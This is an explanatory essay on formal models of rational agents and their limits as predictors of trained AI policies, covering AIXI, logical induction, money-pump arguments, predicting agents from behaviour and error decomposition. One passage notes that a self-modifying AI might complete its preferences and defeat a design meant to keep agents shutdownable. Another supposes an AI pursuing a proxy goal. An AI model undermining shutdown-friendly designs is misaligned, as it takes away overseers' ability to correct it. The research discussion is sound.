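Some of the best-known ideal agents have guarantees that put no usable bound on their error at any particular time. Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) is an expected-utility maximiser that considers every environment a computer program could generate. It gives a program of length L bits an initial weight of 2^(−L), updates the weights by Bayes's rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. If one program is 20 bits longer than another, it starts with about a millionth of the shorter program's weight. If the longer program correctly predicts a series of binary events with certainty, and the shorter one gives each outcome a probability of a half, their weights become equal after 20 observations.

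No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to know what every possible program outputs. Its prediction method does have a bound on error. If a program of L bits generates the probabilities of the observations, the expected total of the squared errors over an infinite run is at most about 0.347L, or about 347 for a program of 1,000 bits. But the errors can occur at any time, and nobody can compute the length of the shortest program for the real world. Tests of Bayesian consistency measure one way in which a language model differs from such a predictor, but not how far along such a run the model is.

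The guarantee does not extend to actions either. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI can behave badly forever if its initial weights are unfortunate. Suppose it gives a high weight to environments in which any departure from a particular routine ends all future reward. As long as the routine yields some reward, AIXI follows it and never gathers evidence that departing from it is safe. The choice of programming language determines the initial weights, so AIXI's optimality is relative to that choice. A result about what AIXI would do therefore does not necessarily describe what policies approach as they become more capable.

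Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops the assumption of unlimited computation and describes an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. Levine explains it as a market in which the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement each day, while a separate process slowly publishes proofs. The agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader that risks only a bounded amount can make unlimited profits from its prices. In the long run, the prices of provable statements tend to 1 and those of refutable statements to 0, and the prices as a whole become consistent.

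Logical inductors are defined by how their prices behave in the long run. A logical inductor whose prices for the first million days are replaced with random numbers is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days. A finite record of a system's probabilities therefore can't confirm or refute that the system is a logical inductor.

No program can calculate a general rate at which the inductor's prices converge. Suppose one could calculate, for every statement, a day after which the statement's price stays within 0.1 of its final value. We could then run the inductor until that day and check whether the price was above a half. This would separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do. Particular inductors may still learn particular kinds of statement quickly, but showing this would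 need a separate proof or measurement.

A result about cooperation shows what engineers would need before they could use such a guarantee. Two programs that can read each other's source code play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can find a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Surprisingly, two FairBots cooperate, by Martin Löb's theorem in logic. The original version searches proofs of unlimited length. Andrew Critch later proved that a version limited to proofs of at most k symbols also cooperates with its copy, once k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem. If the smallest sufficient k is a few thousand symbols, a real program could rely on the argument, but if it is larger than any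 computer could search, two real FairBots would run out of time and defect.

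## What the policy would do under other conditions

Some arguments from the ideal agent to a trained policy depend on conditions that do not currently hold, rather than on a limit. Examples of such conditions are the presence of traders who would exploit an inconsistent policy, or of patients who take a drug that a medical policy has never encountered. According to the best known of these arguments, which concerns the traders, anyone could exploit a system whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, so capable systems will come to satisfy those axioms.

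### A money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate would give up $500 a year for one step up in rank, but not $1,000 for two steps, and so prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, C to B, and B to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

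A candidate who knows in advance which swaps are coming can avoid this. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the last swap costs money. The candidate can predict paying $20 in that swap to trade B for A. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending up with A and $20 less, and the candidate would rather keep C. So the candidate accepts the first swap and refuses the second, keeping C and paying nothing.

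In Gustafsson's solution, the dean asks for the money first. The dean offers to let the candidate keep A for $20 and end the meeting. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer a free swap from A to B, and if the candidate refuses that too, a free swap from A to C. The candidate would accept the last offer and take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20. As long as the candidate's preference for A over B is worth more than $20, the candidate pays to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that with enough extra rounds, the loss can exceed a million dollars.

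He aims to prove that such preferences are irrational. He thinks that whether a person is rational should not depend on luck, so how likely anyone is to meet such a dean is irrelevant to his proof. That likelihood matters a great deal when predicting what AI systems will do, because a policy could keep circular preferences for as long as it is in use if nobody ever makes it the right series of offers.

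### Bales's reconstruction

Bales sets out the argument about AI as three premises: money pumps can justify each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, advanced systems will not be exploitable in this way, and knowing that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. He rejects all three, the last because of the triviality objection.

The premise about the axioms fails for continuity. An agent might consider some outcome so terrible that it would pay a penny to remove any risk of it, whether the risk is 10 per cent or one in a billion. This violates continuity, but the agent gets something it wants for every penny, so it isn't guaranteed to lose. Gustafsson also found only something close to a money pump for this axiom. Bales suggests that modellers could assume continuity for convenience or use a theory of choice without it, although a theory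 with fewer axioms may predict less.

Bales uses company boards to argue against the premise that advanced systems will avoid exploitation. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, but the board's majority preferences form a cycle. Companies under fierce competition still decide by majority vote. Presumably the cycles seldom do them much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

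Bales argues that the same may be true of AI systems. A money pump works only if someone knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods it wants. An adversary without those advantages can still lie to the system, threaten it or trade on better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that developers could use to teach the system about finance, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable when the descriptions of the world are detailed.

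A system with circular preferences faces a further problem if it designs its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives the successor the consistent ranking A, B, C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original system prefers C to A.

Bales accepts only a weaker claim, that the work of making systems capable probably pushes them towards expected-utility maximisation, but mainly in situations they often encounter and perhaps not very far.

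### Preferences with gaps

A different objection concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's do not concern dominated strategies. De Finetti's result on betting does, but it restricts only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem links undominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

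Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar.

A trader can try to exploit such a gap. Suppose the delivery robot has a gap between a hospital run and a school run, and losing one unit of charge on the hospital run would not make it prefer the school run. The robot starts with the hospital run, and the trader offers to replace it with a choice between the school run and the hospital run with one unit less charge. If the robot decides at random whether to accept, and then which run to take, a quarter of the time it ends up on the hospital run with less charge, when it could have kept the same run with more.

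Thornley's remedy is a rule that the robot remembers the options it has turned down and never chooses one it considers worse than any of them. After giving up the hospital run, the robot would refuse the version with less charge and take the school run. The rule never makes the robot act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it works backwards from them. Suppose the robot has turned down A, and the rule now forbids a worse option, B, leaving only C. If C were worse than B, it would also be worse than A. Both remaining options would then be worse than A, and a robot that looked ahead would have kept A.

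Gustafsson rejects this use of the past. He argues that A is a sunk cost once it is gone, and that only the options still available should matter. He thinks the mistake is to give up A at the first step. He also accepts that this pump does not force a loss, because the agent may take B, leaving the trader with an ordinary swap.

Engineers can check whether a trained policy's inputs include its earlier choices and whether those inputs change what it does. A language model with the previous trades in its prompt could follow Thornley's rule, but a policy that sees only the current offer could not. An evaluator can present the robot's second choice with and without a record of the first, and count how often it takes the hospital run with less charge in each case. Memory also has to last for the whole series of trades, because if every conversation starts afresh, a trader can make one swap in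 the first conversation and the other in the second.

A policy that follows the rule can be safe from traders and still not fit any utility function over deliveries and charge. On Monday the robot might choose the school run over the hospital run. On Tuesday, with no earlier refusal constraining it, it might choose the hospital run with less charge over the school run. A utility function that fitted both choices would have to rate the hospital run at least as highly with less charge as with more.

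### Gains that incomplete preferences miss

Avoiding sure losses is a modest standard, because an agent with gaps in its preferences may meet it and still pass up gains. John Wentworth once argued that a committee whose members can each veto a trade is safe from exploitation even without a utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) retracted the claim that nothing is wrong with such a committee's preferences.

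In one example, John and David share a pizza. David's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and John's are 2, 3 and 1. They swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

If each of these two offers comes up 100 times, the pair eat 100 mushroom pizzas and 100 anchovy with the vetoes in place. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they eat 100 anchovy and 100 pepperoni, and each gains 100 units of utility. If the pepperoni offer comes up 200 times instead, David gains nothing from the same agreement. The pair can then agree that David's veto applies with a probability of one half. On average, they eat as much anchovy as before and 100 pepperoni pizzas instead of the 100 mushroom, so both gain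 again.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has a reason to complete its preferences, by contract, commitment or modifying itself. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes a weak form of efficiency, avoiding money pumps, from a strong form, taking every certain gain. One of the speakers expects the strong form to be much rarer in real systems.

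In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that its argument tests only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a veto rule that ignores future trades. Suppose the pair know they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. The veto rule stops them at mushroom. If they looked ahead, they could make the first swap and finish with anchovy or pepperoni. They do not jointly prefer any other available pizza to either of these. But this assumes they know the offers in advance, and in Wentworth and Lorell's example the offers are random. A pair that planned ahead for random offers would be doing something close to signing the contract.

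Wentworth and Lorell admit that their committee is oddly inconsistent, because it thinks about the future when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They suggest this makes sense if something else, such as a designer or gradient descent, adjusts the preferences beforehand. Whether the argument applies to a trained policy then depends on what gradient descent would change.

### Who supplies the exploiter

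Gradient descent changes a policy to increase its reward, whether or not the policy's own preferences favour the change. It would remove a circular preference only if the training episodes included the relevant trades, the policy sometimes refused a bad one, and losing money lowered the reward. Even then, the pressure might be weak. Let q be the share of episodes in which an exploiter appears, ℓ the reward lost in each, and c the average reward that the policy would lose elsewhere by becoming consistent. Removing the inconsistency increases average reward only if

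q · ℓ > c

If the exploiter appears once in 100,000 episodes and takes 20 units, the average loss is 0.0002 units per episode, and a side effect that reduces the return by 0.001 units per episode outweighs it. In a trading simulation with an exploiter in every tenth episode, the average loss is 2 units per episode.

Even strong pressure may not make the policy's preferences consistent. It could learn to refuse swaps with one kind of trader, or to refuse every third swap, and either might increase reward as much as consistent preferences would. An evaluator would have to test the policy with unfamiliar goods and traders to tell these possibilities apart.

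Once a policy is deployed, real people may try to exploit it, such as customers who look for ways to make a shopping assistant give them money. But the weights usually stay fixed while the policy is in use, so losses do not change it directly. The developer has to notice the losses and retrain the policy, or might just limit what it can spend. This process will probably correct the expensive inconsistencies first and may never correct the others. If the mug prices that Tak and colleagues recorded predict real trades, training had left in place a pattern that a trader could exploit. Money-pump indices help to estimate ℓ in the formula but give no information about q.

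A system that could modify itself or train its successor might complete its preferences even if no one were exploiting it, for the reason Wentworth and Lorell give. It would need access to the training process and a good idea of how retraining would change its choices. This matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make agents easier to shut down, and that design would fail if training or self-modification made those preferences complete.

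### Predicting choices in a new environment

Another counterfactual claim uses a policy's observed choices in one environment to predict what it would choose in a different one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an evaluator can infer from the observed choices. Their result can start from behaviour in a single environment, whereas Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem needed an agent that performs well under a family of alterations.

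Bellot and colleagues assume that the policy acts as if it had a causal model of its environment. The model has one equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of other variables and hidden factors. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility in this model, where utility Y lies between 0 and 1.

The observer cannot see the agent's model, so a bridge principle has to connect that model to the data. Bellot and colleagues use a principle they call grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if its model correctly predicts the probabilities of all the variables there under every decision. This is a demanding form of competence, but it covers only the original environment.

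Now suppose something changes. The preference gap between decisions d and d* is the difference between their expected utilities in the agent's model after the change σ:

Δ = E[Y | σ, d] − E[Y | σ, d*]

If Δ is positive, the agent prefers d to d*. The observer does not know which model the agent has, so the observer finds the lowest value of Δ across all models that fit the data. If that value is above zero, the observer can conclude that the agent will not choose d*.

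The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, a tablet and an injection. Each patient belongs to one of five hidden types, all equally common.

| Type | Blood pressure | Tablet | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | fails | works |
| 2 | low | fails | works |
| 3 | low | works | fails |
| 4 | high | works | works |
| 5 | low | fails | fails |

The observer sees only how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. The AI is grounded, so its model predicts these frequencies exactly. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the high level.

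The drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients whose pressure was already high. Among them the injection always works, which contributes 0.4 to its expected utility, and the tablet works half the time, which contributes 0.2. Nobody has seen what happens to the other 60 per cent when their pressure is high. A model that fits the data could predict that a treatment cures all of them or none. Therefore, the injection's expected utility is between 0.4 and 1, and the tablet's is between 0.2 and 0.8.

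The gap in favour of the injection could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of the tablet as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment, even though the AI maximises expected utility perfectly and makes no mistakes about its original environment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the same data. In one, the injection cures 80 per cent of patients on the second drug and the tablet 20 per cent; in the other, the injection cures 40 per cent and the tablet 80 per cent.

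### When a decision can be ruled out

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an intervention that sets a variable to a known value lets the observer rule out a decision. For the two treatments, the condition is simple. Let p be the share of patients who already had high blood pressure, and let s₁ and s₀ be the success rates of the injection and the tablet among them. The observer can rule out the tablet if and only if

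p · (s₁ − s₀) > 1 − p

The left side is the injection's observed advantage, and the right side is the share of patients whose response nobody has seen. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, well below the 0.6 on the right. If 70 per cent of patients had high pressure, the left side would be 0.35 and the right side 0.3, so the observer could rule out the tablet. If half or fewer had high pressure, no success rates would let the observer rule it out. Predictions from behaviour therefore work best when the intervention imposes a condition that was already common.

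Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds become tighter if the intervention sets several variables at once and the AI is also grounded in environments where experimenters have set some of those variables.

Predictions fail completely if the AI learns that the causes of some variable have changed but not how they changed. Then the lowest possible gap between any two decisions is −1, whatever the earlier data. In the medical example, the unspecified change might have switched every patient to the other blood pressure level. Nobody has observed any patient at their new level, so one model that fits the data predicts that the tablet cures everyone and the injection cures no one, and another predicts the opposite.

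Even partial information about the change can tighten the bounds. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients, and everyone knows that 90 per cent of them have high blood pressure. The gap in favour of the injection is then at least −0.55, but the lower bound for the tablet remains −1. If the share were 70 per cent or less, this method would give a lower bound of −1 for both. It may also fail to rule out some decisions that a sharper calculation could.

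### Relaxing the assumptions

Real policies are not perfectly grounded. Bellot and colleagues let the AI's predicted probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event. In the original example, where the second drug fixes everyone's pressure, the lower bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They found these figures by sampling probabilities close to the true ones, which can miss the worst case. Direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

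A discrepancy of δ lowers each gap by at most 2δ, because each gap involves the predicted results of two treatments. In a variant of the example where 90 per cent of patients already had high pressure, the gap in favour of the injection is at least 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 with exact grounding. With a discrepancy of 0.1 it is at least 0.15, so the observer can still rule out the tablet. In the variant with 70 per cent, where the minimum gap with exact grounding is only 0.05, a discrepancy of 0.025 is enough to prevent that conclusion.

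Bellot and colleagues allow for imperfect maximisation by adding a margin λ. They assume the agent reliably rejects a decision only if another is better by more than λ, so the observer can rule out the tablet only if the lowest gap is above λ. In the 90 per cent variant, the conclusion holds for any margin below 0.35. A policy that samples its answers may have no sharp margin. Under the noise model from the delivery robot example, with a gap of 0.35 and a noise level of 0.05, the policy still chooses the tablet about once in 1,100 cases. The observer can then conclude only that the choice is rare, which may not be enough if a single wrong choice would be disastrous.

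The AI might also have learned a goal that only resembles the intended one. Suppose it maximises its own measure of recovery, Y*, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases the doctors record as successes. The lower bounds in the original example are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

Even if the two measures agreed in every recorded success, the first bound would be −0.6 instead of −0.4. The assumption doesn't limit how often the AI counts a patient as recovered when the doctors do not, so the tablet's failures could all be successes by the AI's measure. A bound of this form can never exceed zero, so it cannot rule out any decision. The observer needs a second assumption, for example that the AI counts at most 10 per cent of recorded failures as successes. In the 90 per cent variant, the gap in favour of the injection is then at least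 0.215, compared with 0.35 when the goals are identical.

The conclusion holds under each of these modest departures from the ideal separately, but not under all of them together. With both assumptions about the goal and a discrepancy of 0.1 in the AI's predictions, the lowest gap in the same variant is 0.035. If we also allow a margin of 0.05 for imperfect maximisation, the observer can no longer rule out the tablet.

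Knowledge of causes, by contrast, can tighten the bounds on what the policy would do. If no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, patients who already had high pressure are a fair guide to everyone else. The injection would then cure everyone on the second drug, while the tablet would cure half of them, and the observer could rule out the tablet even in the original example. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under the weaker assumption that no such factor exists among patients who share some observed characteristic. It is not enough for the doctors to know that the assumption is true, because it must hold in the AI's own model.

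The theorems all also assume unlimited data, no feedback loops between variables, and data that include every decision in every situation. The last of these assumptions excludes a policy that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Bellot and colleagues note that developers might train an AI never to take a harmful action, whatever its expected utility, and that such an AI would need different predictions. The most important premise is that the policy still chooses by expected utility after the change, which a policy that prescribes injections from habit would not do.

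### Counterfactuals that someone can test

The hospital can settle the question about the second drug by showing the AI simulated patients whose blood pressure the drug has fixed, making sure the AI knows this, and recording which treatment it chooses. If the AI reliably chooses the injection, the observer can discard every model in which the tablet is better by more than λ. A few such trials may reveal more about this choice than any amount of data from the original patients. But the result applies only to the intervention tested, unless there is separate evidence that the policy treats another one the same way.

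The claim about exploitation concerns how policies change, so it needs a mechanism. Researchers could train several copies of a policy with exploiters in none, 1 per cent or 10 per cent of the episodes, then test for circular preferences among goods that the exploiters never traded. If circular preferences become rarer as exploiters become more common, that is the kind of dependable trend a counterfactual idealisation needs. Researchers would still have to estimate how often a policy meets exploiters in ordinary training. If the policy becomes consistent only about the goods in its training, the trend supports a much narrower prediction.

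For some counterfactuals, neither approach is available. Bellot and colleagues ask how an AI believes a patient would have fared as a member of a different group, such as another sex. If such patients have an average utility of 0.7, the AI could believe that the change would have shifted their average utility by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. That range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so the AI's treatment decisions alone can never show whether it considers its decisions fair in this sense. An evaluator can change the sex recorded in the patient's file and see whether the AI prescribes a different treatment, but this tests how the policy responds to the file, not what it believes would have happened to the patient.

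## Variables the model leaves out

The observer in the medical example knew which variables mattered: blood pressure, treatment and recovery. An expected-utility model of a language-model agent has a similarly short list of variables: the options, their possible outcomes, and the agent's probabilities and utilities. The agent's choices may also depend on the wording of the prompt, the role it assigns, random token sampling, how long the network can compute, what the agent has in memory, and whether it classifies the situation as a test.

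Researchers have measured the effects of several variables that expected-utility models leave out. Small changes in formatting can alter a language model's answers, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. The article covers a study by Manuel Cherep and other researchers on nudges, which change how a choice looks without changing the options.

Memory can affect risk-taking without affecting beliefs. In *Memory and Generative AI*, Zheng (2025) showed a model images before it made financial decisions. The model took more risk after seeing images with positive emotional content, even though it could form perfectly Bayesian beliefs. Zheng attributes this to the memories the images cue, and tested the explanation by editing a model's memories through further training. An evaluator who checked only the model's probabilities would miss the effect.

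Economists and computer scientists have long worried about limits on computation. As *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* recounts, Herbert Simon pointed out that real economic agents have limited time and powers of deliberation, and I. J. Good described a second type of rationality, in which an agent also chooses which computations to run. Suppose a delivery robot could find a route worth one more unit of utility by computing for another minute, but would lose two units through the delay. An observer who leaves out computing time would record a regret of one unit, although the robot was right to stop.

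### When an omission is harmless

Let f(x, z) be the probability that the robot takes the short cut, where x stands for the variables in the model, such as the odds of getting through, and z for an omitted one, such as the wording of the dispatcher's message. If changing the wording never moves f by more than 0.02, the modeller can ignore wording and accept an error of up to 0.02.

A variable with a larger effect may still average out, as sampling noise does when the prediction concerns a total. If the robot takes the short cut with probability 0.9 on each of 1,000 independent trips, the share of trips on which it does so will typically be within one percentage point of 90 per cent. Predicting this share accurately is not enough if a single wrong turn would be a disaster.

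For wording, averaging out also requires the same mix of wordings in testing and in use. Suppose f is 0.9 under nine wordings and 0.3 under a tenth. If all ten are equally common in testing, the average is 0.84. If the tenth makes up half of the messages in use, the average falls to 0.60. In general, the average can move by at most

R · t

where R is the largest difference that wording makes (0.6) and t is the total variation distance between the two mixes (0.4). The product here is 0.24, which is exactly the fall from 0.84 to 0.60.

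An omitted variable can also have a large effect on every option that cancels out when the options are compared. If an encouraging message makes every road more attractive by the same amount, the difference between the roads stays the same, and under the noise model only that difference affects the choice. The message would still matter in a choice between driving and staying at the depot. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports a variable that similarly matters for some predictions but not others. When GPT-4 played a teenager, it became less averse to losses, but its aversion to risk did not change. Leaving out the role would therefore cause errors in predicting loss aversion but not risk aversion. The role also had a different effect when GPT-4 advised a person of a certain age instead of playing one.

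Finally, the omitted variable should not be correlated with one that the model includes. If the dispatcher always writes more urgently when it snows, testers will attribute the effect of urgency to snow, and the model's prediction will be wrong when a calm message arrives on a snowy day.

### Approximate causal abstraction

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) provides a general way to state the error. It compares a detailed causal model of a system with a coarse one. For a language-model agent, the detailed model would contain the input tokens, the network's internal activity and its output. The coarse model would contain an agent's probabilities, utilities and choices. A function τ translates each detailed state into a coarse one, and a function ω does the same for interventions. For instance, replacing "the road is clear" with "the road is half blocked"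 in the prompt might count as lowering the agent's probability of getting through to 0.5.

There are then two routes to a prediction. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention first and run the agent model. The agent model is an exact abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same place. It is an approximate abstraction with error α if, for every allowed intervention i and every background condition,

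d(τ(network after i), agent model after ω(i)) ≤ α

where d is a measure of distance between coarse states. (The full definition also uses whichever translation of the background conditions gives the smallest error.) Some detailed variables have no counterpart in the coarse model and τ ignores them. Those are the neglected variables, and their effects contribute to α.

In the El Niño example, the detailed model has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid over the Pacific, while the coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature. Many different wind maps count as the same coarse state, and the coarse model, which climate researchers learned from the data, predicts only approximately what follows from each map. Similarly, many different prompts can contain the information that the robot's chance of getting through is 0.7.

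Suppose the agent model predicts that the robot will then take the short cut with probability 0.88. The error is 0.02 for nine of the ten wordings above and 0.58 for the tenth, so α is at least 0.58. Beckers and colleagues also define an average version, which requires a probability for each way of carrying out a coarse intervention. If the ten wordings are equally common, the average error is 0.076. A further version gives the probability of a large error, which here is 0.1 for errors above 0.5.

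The case for averaging is that someone who sets a room to 70°F can ignore the possibility that the heater will superheat one corner and freeze the rest, because they know roughly how heaters work. An AI developer may know as little about how users will phrase their requests as about the network itself. A hostile user can also deliberately search for a wording that makes the model fail, so the worst-case error is the relevant one for that user.

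Beckers and colleagues also show that an error can grow when τ maps the network to the agent. Suppose a simplified network stays within α of the real one, and an agent model fits the simplified network exactly. The agent model's error about the real network can be as large as kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies a difference. For example, suppose the network scores two roads 5.00 and 5.01 and always takes the one with the higher score. Adding 0.02 to the first score reverses the choice. If the choices are coded as 0 and 1, a difference of 0.02 in the score becomes a difference of 1 in the choice, so k is at least 50. A close match to a network's internal activity therefore does not guarantee a close match to its decisions.

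Some interventions on the coarse model may have no meaning. Beckers and colleagues ask what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while keeping its pressure and volume constant. Raising the agent's utility for a late parcel without changing its beliefs is just as unclear until someone specifies which changes to the network would count. Interpretability researchers have adopted causal abstraction to specify such changes, as *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes.

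Tak and colleagues found that two apparently reasonable ways of inducing emotions in Qwen3-4B gave different results. They either prompted the model to simulate a feeling or added a vector to its internal activity. Sadness from a prompt somewhat increased its preference for the urn with known proportions, whereas sadness from a vector reduced it. Fear from a prompt almost stopped the model from gambling, whatever the odds. Fear from a vector also reduced its gambling, but its choices still depended on the pay-off. An agent model with one variable for sadness and one for fear cannot match both sets of results.

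### A hidden role

Consistent preferences can look inconsistent when an expected-utility model leaves out the role a language model has adopted. Suppose a language model adopts one of three equally frequent roles at the start of each conversation, and in each role it ranks three options in a fixed order.

| Role | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
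| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Each role's preferences are coherent, but the pooled answers form a cycle, like the votes of Bales's company board. Over many conversations, the language model prefers A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. The bell-curve model that Mazeika and colleagues used has to put at least one of these three probabilities at a half or lower, so its estimate of that probability is wrong by at least a sixth.

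If the evaluator asks each of the three questions in a separate conversation, the answers form a cycle a third of the time, more often than coin tosses would. If the evaluator asks all three in one conversation, the answers never form a cycle. Once the model of the agent includes the role, two answers are enough to identify the role and predict the third answer with certainty.

Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, since it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Fixing the role allows a fair test of rationality, but a developer who wants to predict a product's behaviour also needs to vary the role, because users and other programs will vary it.

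Assigning a role to a model appears to do more than select which coherent ranking of options it follows. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on budget problems in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), with 100 runs for each type of problem. The model's choices were fully consistent in 95 runs about risk, 89 about time, 81 about sharing and 92 about food, whereas 99.9 per cent of simulated choosers that picked at random contradicted themselves. Wen's *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (2025) extended the comparison to agents with assigned specialities, such as biotechnology expert and economist. According to Andrews, the assigned roles substantially reduced consistency.

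If each role simply had its own utility function, a test within one role would show no loss of coherence. Wen's result therefore suggests that a role can disturb how an agent chooses as well as what it aims for. Tak and colleagues distinguish the same two possibilities for emotions, which might change an agent's preferences but leave them coherent, or might make them less coherent. In their tests, emotional prompts and vectors both modestly reduced compliance with the axioms, and stronger versions reduced it more. A separate utility function for each state may still be a fair approximation, with a larger error in some states than in others.

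The size of that error in one kind of task is hard to infer from its size in another. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) measured how consistently language models kept to assigned personas in surveys, essays, social media posts and conversations. Consistency varied with the persona and was higher in structured tasks such as surveys. Scores from different kinds of task mostly had low correlations, so a model that keeps to a persona in a survey may not keep to it in a conversation.

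### Networks as several subagents

Some theorists treat a network as a group of agents instead of one agent with an extra variable. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the subagent predicts and what it favours. The subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They model the network's behaviour as a pool of these distributions, with a weight β for each subagent.

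There are two standard ways to pool. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that this amounts to random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one subagent to decide alone. The hidden roles work this way. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities instead:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … / Z

where Z makes the results add up to 1. This is what happens when parts of a network each add a score for every token and a final step turns the totals into probabilities.

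Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent does at least as well, by its own utility, under the pool as it would alone. Linear pooling can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling has the same limit with two outcomes, but with three or more it can benefit every subagent. Suppose two equally weighted subagents give the outcomes probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). The logarithmic pool is about (0.918, 0.041, 0.041). Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the pool gives more weight to the outcome they both favour. Under linear pooling, it falls to −0.417.

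A single-agent description is more likely to fit some groups of subagents than others. A logarithmic pool of compatible subagents behaves like one agent with blended preferences in every conversation, while a random dictatorship behaves like different agents on different occasions. An evaluator can tell them apart by checking whether answers within one conversation predict each other better than answers from separate conversations do.

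The theory does not show that real networks contain subagents. Any probability distribution counts as an agent under its definitions, and one can split the scores behind a network's output into sums in endlessly many ways. The claim that one part of such a sum is a subagent is a bridge principle and would need independent evidence, such as a component that pushes the network towards the same outcome across many tasks, with the push disappearing when researchers remove the component.

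### The Hot Mess study

Sampling noise and wording matter most if their effects grow on the long, difficult tasks people will entrust to capable agents. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this by dividing AI models' errors into a consistent part and a variable part. They wanted to know whether future systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal.

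They use the statistical identity

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. Statisticians usually calculate these by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues kept one trained model and asked it the same question repeatedly. They define error-incoherence as the share of total error, summed over all questions, that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its average answer is right, so that all its error comes from variance.

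For example, suppose an agent's programs pass a unit test in 40 per cent of attempts. If a pass counts as 1, a failure as 0 and the target is 1, the average squared error is 0.6. The average result is 0.4, which misses the target by 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.36. The remaining 0.24 is variance. The error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, 0.24/0.6 = 0.4.

The main measure of error for multiple-choice questions is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. The average answer is then the geometric mean of the model's probabilities across samples, rescaled to add up to 1. If there are two options and the model gives the right one 0.9 in one sample and 0.1 in another, the average answer gives it 0.5. The mean error over the two samples is 1.20, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance. Other error measures gave qualitatively similar results.

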